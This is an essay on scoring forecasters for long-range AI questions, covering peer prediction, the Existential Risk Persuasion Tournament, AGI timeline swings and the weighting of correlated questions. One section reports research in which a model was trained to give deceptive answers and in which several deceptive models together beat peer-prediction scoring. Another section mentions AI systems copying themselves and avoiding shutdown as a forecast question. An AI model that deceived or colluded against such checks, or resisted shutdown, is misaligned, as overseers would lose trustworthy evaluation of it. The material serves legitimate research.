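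These clues must be independent once the outcome is fixed. Forecasters who rely on the same few papers about AI violate this condition, no matter how many take part. The theorem also assumes a common prior and fully rational forecasters. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions to guarantee honesty, but they eventually pay out based on the outcome, which limits how long a shared mistake can stay profitable.

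Like closing-line value, the payment identifies accurate forecasters only if the final forecast is more accurate than the earlier ones. Srinivasan and colleagues support their design with proofs, and say that experiments on related methods are limited and have had mixed results.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models make it possible to apply peer prediction to written answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer:

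score = ln P(third model's answer, given the first model's answer) − ln P(third model's answer)

The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to judge. An honest answer should help it predict other honest answers more than a misleading one would. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately optimal when there are enough models and experts with representative views.

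Their training experiment supports the claim that these scores reward honesty. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it next to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers.

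Evidence that the scores identify accurate models is weaker. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 got higher average scores, as they should. Across subjects, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50, but it varied widely:

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
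| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The questions came from academic tests with known answers, so none of these correlations measures forecasting skill. Forecasts about politics or AI policy probably resemble the subjects where the method did badly more than they resemble mathematics.

The scores were also poor at identifying individual correct answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with right-or-wrong answers are always low, but this doesn't explain why the largest expert's scores tended to be higher for wrong answers.

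Collusion remains a problem. In one test with four models, honest models scored higher when only one model was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when at least two were. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, although its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proofs cover deception by a single model and don't rule out coordinated deception.

Models can make the same mistake without colluding. If several of them learned the same false claim in training, one model's answer helps the expert predict the others' answers, so the mistake can earn a high score. The high error correlations between language models described earlier suggest this could happen often.

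*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses a simpler procedure in which each model ranks anonymous answers from the whole group, including its own. This is peer review rather than peer prediction, because the models aren't rewarded in a way that makes honest ranking their best strategy. The rankings may still identify good answers, but only if the models can recognize good answers and have no reason to favor their own.

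## What long-run tournaments show about AI-risk forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, on questions that nobody can score for decades. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and the rest experts, estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats were to devastate humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute said it was testing whether people who are good at both predicting other participants' forecasts and explaining their own are also likely to be reliable long-range forecasters.

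### The tournament and its risk estimates

Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's authors, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The stages took place between June and October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

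Every participant answered the main questions about existential risk and a random selection of shorter-run questions. For the shorter-run questions, the organizers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030. For later dates, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but only the predictions about other people earned money. Participants therefore had no financial reason to move their own forecasts for those dates toward the group's, but they weren't paid for accuracy either.

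Hadshar and the institute report the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
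| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but the outcome will hardly help to choose between them. If there is no catastrophe by then, the experts' Brier score will be only about 0.00001 worse.

Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, for which there are historical data. They disagreed most about risks without such data, where the experts were more pessimistic.

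The truth may also lie outside the range between the two groups. Karger said that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real. The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw examples of low-probability events gave much lower estimates. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

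### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The table compares each group's median with the median of its top fifth by reciprocal score.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
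| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores identify accurate forecasters, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar thinks it plausible that they do, but notes that nobody has established whether the scores correlate with accuracy over long horizons. The result for experts is also fragile because it is the median of only five people, and therefore a single person's answer.

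Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Familiarity with each other's views, rather than skill at forecasting AI, may therefore explain part of their advantage.

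People may also get good scores by assuming that others agree with them. Suppose one participant puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.5%, another puts it at 10%, and each expects everyone else to agree. The superforecasters' median is 0.38% and the experts' is 3%, so the first participant is off by 0.12 and 2.5 percentage points, and the second by 9.62 and 7. The first gets the better score on both questions, though neither understands the other participants. This probably doesn't fully explain the scores, because superforecasters predicted the experts' views as well as experts did, even though the two groups' views differed.

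*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published analysis of the tournament, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Their own forecasts were unusually extreme for the long run but not for the short run, and four months of discussion changed neither side's forecasts much. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when outcomes are too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

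A forecaster could show the same pattern without this bias. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for the next fifty. Karger similarly said in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Rational people could also overestimate others' concern somewhat because, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum example, people who hold a view can reasonably treat it as evidence that others hold it too. This justification is weaker once they have spent months reading the others' arguments.

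The lack of persuasion is also hard to interpret. Median estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100 did fall during the tournament, from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts make changes of opinion hard to measure but matter less for the final estimates, because the people who stayed had barely changed their minds.

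### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI benchmarks, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

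Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change program, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The programs did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of good judgment.

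The similar overall scores conceal differences between subjects. On four questions about AI progress, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and superforecasters gave the lowest:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
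| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may therefore tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

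The AI results favor the experts, but less strongly than they appear to. On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was about 2 to 4 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

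### Later forecasts were also too slow

Forecasts from before and after 2022 mostly missed in the same direction, so the tournament's errors probably did not come from one unlucky year. If they had, later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier exercise that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the actual results fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

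The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, checked its forecasts and others in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
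| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

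Task length is the time a task would take a person. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An evaluator might reasonably have discounted their forecasts because they have a commercial motive to exaggerate, but in this period their forecasts were more accurate than those of the more cautious majority.

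The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

A rule that favored the most aggressive forecasts would also have made mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It gave the leading AI company revenue of $38 billion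 a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The shared error was about what AI systems can do, and it doesn't necessarily extend to AI's effects on the world, which risk estimates also depend on.

Superforecasters don't always predict the slowest AI progress. In February 2026, the panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 results on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median predictions of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, so the superforecasters' date will probably be the closest. Many of them expected AI to beat the benchmark early partly because they thought the benchmark was flawed. One pointed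 out that if enough AI systems took the test, a system would eventually pass by chance.

### What a consensus score would have rewarded

These results show how scoring forecasts by their distance from a consensus can go wrong. Suppose that in 2022 one person gave AI a 60% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and another gave it 2%. The table shows how each would have scored against the two groups' forecasts and against the outcome. Lower scores are better.

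| Forecast | Distance from superforecasters (2.3%) | Distance from experts (8.6%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.160 |
| 2% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.960 |

Scoring against either reference group puts the less accurate person far ahead. Using experts instead of superforecasters reduces the more accurate person's penalty but doesn't change the ranking. Extremizing, which helped on Good Judgment Project questions, would have made the error larger. The formula given earlier lowers the superforecasters' average probability on the four AI questions from 9.7% to 1.1%, and the experts' from 24.6% to about 10%.

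The forecasts erred in the same direction on one AI benchmark after another, so asking more questions wouldn't have made the errors cancel out. Peer-distance scores for questions about AI capabilities between 2021 and 2025 would mostly have measured how much forecasters shared the common underestimate.

The consensus was much better across all resolved questions. Participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so distance from the median might still have identified careless forecasters. An evaluator who relied on an overall average could easily have missed that the score was failing on AI questions.

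Comparing forecasts with a later consensus might have revealed the error sooner, because forecasters would have seen the benchmark results improve. The tournament couldn't show this because participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022.

### Accuracy on short questions didn't favor either side on risk

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

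With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15. Accuracy on a few dozen questions is also partly luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in accuracy, the true correlation could still be about 0.2. The data therefore rule out a strong link between short-run accuracy and a particular view of risk, but not a modest one.

Short-run skill may still help on long-run questions even if short-run accuracy has almost no correlation with estimates of AI risk. Suppose the true risk is 2%, and unskilled forecasters are as likely to guess too high as too low. Skilled forecasters' estimates would then be closer to 2%, but neither higher nor lower on average. The correlation measures whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates of AI risk. Only later outcomes can show whether those estimates are more accurate.

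Short-run questions may also have little to do with what the two sides disagree about. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.1%. According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but their views barely converged. They also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

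One of these questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower the estimate only to about 0.09% if the answer is no. A negative answer would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the skeptics are right.

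The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe disaster within the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

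The benchmark results suggest that superforecasters' timelines were too slow, but correcting them would not resolve most of their disagreement with experts in the original tournament. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI that could fully replace human labor arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from their unconditional 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even when superforecasters assumed that such AI was coming, their median was lower than the experts' median without that assumption.

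### Evidence from longer horizons

Only studies that waited years for outcomes can show directly how well skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, short-term and long-term performance had a correlation of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. If skill is normally distributed, someone at the 98th percentile on short-term questions would be expected to reach about the 86th percentile for long-term calibration and the 82nd for discrimination, which is still a real advantage but much smaller than the short-term record suggests.

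This is consistent with the tournament's near-zero correlations. Tetlock compared one measure of accuracy with another, while the institute compared accuracy with opinions that nobody can score yet. His result gives some reason to listen to forecasters with good records, but the institute's shows that those forecasters disagree about risk.

A later study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no short-term advantage. By analogy, the AI experts' better results on benchmarks are a reason to give more weight to their longer forecasts of AI capabilities. The analogy is weaker for catastrophes, because the forecasters in 1988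 could study four decades of nuclear proliferation, while no AI catastrophe of the kind covered by the tournament has happened.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

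## Building an evaluation for long-horizon AI questions

An evaluator can combine several early measures that fail for different reasons, since none is reliable enough alone to show whose forecasts for 2050 deserve weight. The evaluator defines the target questions, chooses the measures, fixes the scoring dates and reference groups, tests the forecasters on questions that resolve soon, and reports each measure separately. The first three steps should be finished before anyone submits a forecast, because later changes could favor a particular person, even by accident.

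### Defining the target questions

The evaluator starts by listing the questions that matter and checking whether anyone could ever score them. Extinction is the hardest case. People can score forecasts of whether AI will kill everyone before 2100 only if it doesn't, and a forecast of 0% would then get the best Brier score, whatever the risk really was. It is better to score forecasts of a catastrophe that most people would survive, and to report extinction forecasts without scoring them.

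Prediction markets can't price the risk of extinction either. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its buyer, because the buyer would be dead when it paid. Its price should be near zero even if the risk is 30%.

Two people can get around this by having the skeptic pay first. Suppose the skeptic hands over $100 in 2026, and the worried person promises to repay a larger sum in 2050 if humanity still exists. At 4% annual interest, $100 grows to about $256 by then, so a borrower who is sure of surviving breaks even by repaying $256. A borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction breaks even at $285, because they expect only a 90% chance of having to repay. Repaying $285 is equivalent to an ordinary loan at about 4.5%. A 10% risk of extinction therefore raises the break-even interest rate by only half a percentage point, which ordinary differences in borrowing rates could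 easily hide.

Contracts on events that people survive can pay out, but they tie up money for years. Suppose an event has no chance of happening by 2040, but the market price implies a 10% chance. A trader who knows it won't happen can pay 90 cents for the opposite contract and collect $1 in 14 years. That return is less than 0.8% a year, which is worse than almost any savings account, so the trader has no reason to correct the price.

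The possible error is large. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, a certain $1 in 14 years is worth 58 cents today. For an event with a true probability of 10%, a "yes" contract is therefore worth about 6 cents and a "no" contract about 52 cents. Well-informed traders will buy "yes" only below 6 cents and "no" only below 52 cents, which requires a "yes" price above 48 cents. Any "yes" price between 6 and 48 cents can therefore persist. Most of that range is above 10 cents, so small probabilities on distant questions tend to stay overpriced. An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money it holds.

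Platforms such as Metaculus avoid these problems because forecasters don't stake money. But the forecasters then have little to lose from a careless answer about 2050, so the evaluator has to pay them or motivate them in some other way.

### Choosing measures that add to one another

The correlations in earlier sections show how well each measure predicts accuracy by itself. Two measures that correlate highly with accuracy may still contain the same information, so that using both gains little. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested this with the Good Judgment Project forecasters using LASSO regression, which gives a measure zero weight unless it improves the predictions enough to outweigh a penalty for complexity.

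The researchers calculated each measure on half of a forecaster's questions and used it to predict error on the other half, then swapped the halves. None of the measures in the table uses outcomes. Each weight is the predicted change in standardized error when that measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A negative weight therefore means that higher values of the measure predict better accuracy.

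| Measure | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of first forecasts from peers | 0.137 | 0.098 |
| How extreme first forecasts are | −0.060 | −0.042 |
| Number of updates per question | −0.031 | −0.033 |
| Average size of updates | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Fluid intelligence tests | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| Political knowledge test | 0 | 0 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced degree | 0 | 0 |
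| Self-rated expertise | 0 | 0 |

Peer distance has the largest weight in both runs. The extremity of someone's first forecasts has the second largest, although its correlation with error was only −0.15 on its own. People who give extreme probabilities also tend to be further from their peers, with a correlation of about 0.3, which partly hides the link between extremity and accuracy until the regression includes both measures.

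Update size overlaps heavily with peer distance, so its weight changes a lot between runs. The number of updates overlaps less and adds about the same amount in each run. An evaluator who already has peer distance should therefore add it before update size, although both update measures are easy to fake.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a measure. People's self-rated expertise correlated at 0.97 between the two halves of their questions, but its correlation with accuracy was 0.00.

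A second regression added people's past accuracy, as if half of the questions had already resolved. It also included their peer distance for the questions where it was predicting their accuracy. Peer distance had weights of 0.109 and 0.116 in the two runs, while two overlapping measures of past accuracy had combined weights of 0.115 and 0.110. Early measures such as peer distance can therefore still help when forecasters have a track record.

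These weights are only a rough guide. LASSO shrinks them, a weight above zero may not be statistically significant, and a weight of zero can mean that another measure contains the same information.

The regression couldn't include consistency, because the Good Judgment website forced the probabilities within each forecast to add up. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite other research in which an 18-item test of coherence correlated with error at −0.50, and a 9-item version at −0.39. These results are promising, but nobody has shown how much measuring consistency adds to measuring peer distance. The best reason to include consistency on long-range questions is that it doesn't depend on what other people think.

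Atanasov and Himmelstein also judged how useful each kind of measure would be in two imaginary tournaments, one inside a company and one on existential risk with questions lasting up to a hundred years:

| Kind of measure | Company, short questions | Existential risk, long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Highest | Low |
| Comparison with peers | High | Highest |
| Behavior, such as updating | High | High |
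| Intelligence and thinking style | Moderate | Moderate |
| Knowledge tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Other signs of expertise | Low | Low |

Accuracy's rating drops to "low" because it can't be measured until too late, and comparison with peers is rated "highest" mainly because it is still available. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, made before the first results of the 2022 tournament. On the tournament's AI benchmark questions, peer distance would have favored people who shared the common underestimate. The "highest" rating therefore looks too generous for questions about AI capabilities, and peer distance needs to be paired with a measure that a shared mistake can't distort in the same way.

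### Fixing dates and reference groups

A later consensus is a reasonable stand-in for the outcome when forecasters receive most of the relevant evidence in the meantime. Over three months, they learn a lot about next quarter's inflation but almost nothing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A change in the consensus on the 2100 question therefore mostly reflects a change in opinion, and anticipating it shows skill at predicting opinion.

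Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive illustrate the problem. Metaculus has long asked when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. The table's values for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Those for January 2025 and January 2026 come from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The February and March 2026 values come from copies kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, and the latest is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. The last column compares each value with the forecast of an imaginary person who always said January 2032.

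| When Metaculus gave the estimate | Estimated arrival | Compared with January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | 25 years later |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 3 months earlier |
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6 months earlier |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 22 months later |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 15 months later |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 7 months later |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | 21 months earlier |

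This person's forecast of 2032 would have had one of the worst peer-distance scores in 2022. A year later, it would have been almost identical to the consensus and scored very well, although nobody yet knows whether it is right.

The choice of scoring date can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in January 2025 one person forecast that an event would happen in January 2029 and another forecast January 2034. Measured against the consensus as it stood in January 2026, the 2034 forecast was off by two months and the 2029 forecast by almost five years. Measured against the consensus as it stood in December 2026, the 2029 forecast was off by 15 months and the 2034 forecast by nearly four years. An evaluator who could choose between these scoring dates after seeing the results could make either person the winner.

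The reasons for the swing suggest that much of it was a change in opinion. In January 2026, Wiblin explained that forecasters had moved their dates back partly because most of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, which would soon become too expensive to extend. By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn this argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found that AI systems still cost only about 3% as much as people on software tasks, even as the tasks got longer. A forecaster who had doubted the cost argument all along would have scored badly against the January consensus.

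Wiblin adds that moods about AI have swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality." The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and continued at that pace through 2025, while forecasters were moving their dates back. But forecasters also got new evidence, as AI agents became much more useful around December 2025 and AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected. Scoring forecasters against the later consensus can't show whether they foresaw these developments or the change in mood.

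The group of forecasters behind a consensus can also change. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted that an estimate for a less demanding kind of AGI had just fallen by six years, to 2036. One commenter said it had been 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. Another pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, so the newcomers might have moved the estimate without anyone changing their mind. If all 70 newcomers gave dates before the old median, the new median would be at about the 38th percentile of the old forecasts.

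An evaluator can prevent this by naming the members of the reference group in advance and asking the same people on each scoring date. If some drop out, the evaluator should compare only the answers of those who replied both times.

In July 2020, Metaculus opened a question asking what the consensus AGI date among top forecasters would be two years later. The 81 people who answered gave a final median of May 2035, and the middle half of their distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters' consensus turned out to be June 2030.

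The crowd's guess was reasonable. When the question closed in April 2022, its median was close to 2036, the date Leong had reported two weeks earlier. Forecasters who could tell which way the consensus would move should already have moved their own estimates, so the current consensus is usually a sensible prediction of the next one. The consensus then moved by several years in about two months. People who had guessed an earlier date scored best, whatever their reasons, and a single movement can't show whether they were skilled.

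One date in this history has passed. In 2023, The Decoder reported that forecasters expected the less demanding kind of AGI in January 2026. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecasts, the question was still open and the estimate had moved to April 2028. This is only weak evidence against the 2023 forecasters, because the event has an even chance of coming after a median date. But anyone who had moved toward 2026 ahead of the crowd would have earned a good score in 2023 and kept it after the estimate moved later.

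The safest plan is to commit to several scoring dates, such as six months, one year and two years after the forecast, and to publish the results for all of them. If the ranking changes between dates, the evaluator shouldn't treat any ranking as evidence of skill.

### Counting questions that move together

A longer list of AI questions doesn't necessarily provide more evidence, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI improves. Forecasters also tend to revise their predictions in the same direction. FutureSearch tracked when several well-known forecasters expected AGI and found that between 2023 and 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while others, including Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

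Suppose a forecaster's gains over the consensus have the same correlation, *ρ*, on every pair of questions. Then *n* questions provide as much information about the average gain as this number of independent questions:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

| Correlation | 20 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

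At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred questions provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding another 900 changes almost nothing. Someone who expects fast progress will be right on nearly all of them or wrong on nearly all of them, so a leaderboard based on such questions mostly records the result of one bet. Paleka and colleagues gave a similar warning about forecasters who assume a particular election result.

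The evaluator can group questions by what their outcomes depend on, average the scores within each group, and treat each group as one data point. It also helps to ask which of two milestones will come first. A forecaster who expects every milestone two years too soon will do badly on all questions about dates. That error largely cancels if the question is whether AI will run a profitable shop before it writes a bestselling novel, so the forecaster's answer depends more on what they know about shops and novels.

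Conditional questions can have the same effect. The evaluator can ask what share of call center jobs will disappear by 2035 if AI reaches a stated level of ability by 2030. The evaluator can then compare how people who disagree about the speed of progress expect AI to affect employment, though only if AI reaches that level.

### Testing forecasters on questions that resolve soon

The evaluator next needs questions that are related to the target but resolve within a year or two. The answers show which forecasters are accurate in the short run and whether the chosen early measures rank this group correctly. If peer distance fails to predict accuracy on next year's AI questions, it would be unwise to trust it on questions about 2050.

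*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes pairing every distant question with a reciprocal-scoring question, which asks forecasters to predict another group's forecasts and gives them a score within days. Evaluators can then use short-horizon questions to check whether people who predict the other group well also predict outcomes well, and how quickly that correlation weakens as the horizon grows. The paper predicted that skill at predicting other people's forecasts would fade more slowly than skill at predicting events, but noted that nobody knew how fast either would fade.

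Forecasters' accuracy is less stable from one season to the next than between random halves of the same questions, so an evaluator should spread the short questions over at least two years instead of asking the same number in one month.

AI forecasters need to be tested live, on questions that have not yet resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, points out that most claims of bots matching the best humans have relied on resolved questions, and that large live tests have not reliably reproduced those results. The systems may also have seen human predictions in their training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and discussing it since May 2023, so a model trained after that date could repeat the market's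 forecast.

Memorization is a bigger problem for long-range questions because people have been publishing forecasts of AGI for years. A language model that gives the consensus date may be remembering it, so its closeness to human forecasts is poor evidence of judgment. New questions are a fairer test if the model answers them before any human forecasts are public.

Accuracy on near-term questions may not distinguish between competing long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI before 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

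Epoch AI also explains why benchmarks can't settle the argument. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks measure little of what it requires. This is an important difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. If both predict next year's scores correctly, their main disagreement will remain untested.

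### Finding informative indicators

An evaluator can choose near-term questions by asking forecasters which answers would change their minds, rather than by intuition. In a conditional question, a forecaster gives the probability of the final event if some earlier indicator occurs, and again if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a serious accident by 2030. They put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% if the accident happens and about 0.6% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the catastrophe risk should then be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.6%, or about 1%.

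The usefulness of an indicator depends on how likely it is as well as how much it would change the forecast. Using the Brier score, its value is the expected squared change in the final forecast:

*a*(1 − *a*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)²

Here *a* is the chance of the indicator, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the estimates of the final risk with and without it. The highest possible value is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overall risk, because that is how much the forecaster would gain by learning the final answer. In the example, the accident question is worth about 0.00018 out of a possible 0.0099, or just under 2%.

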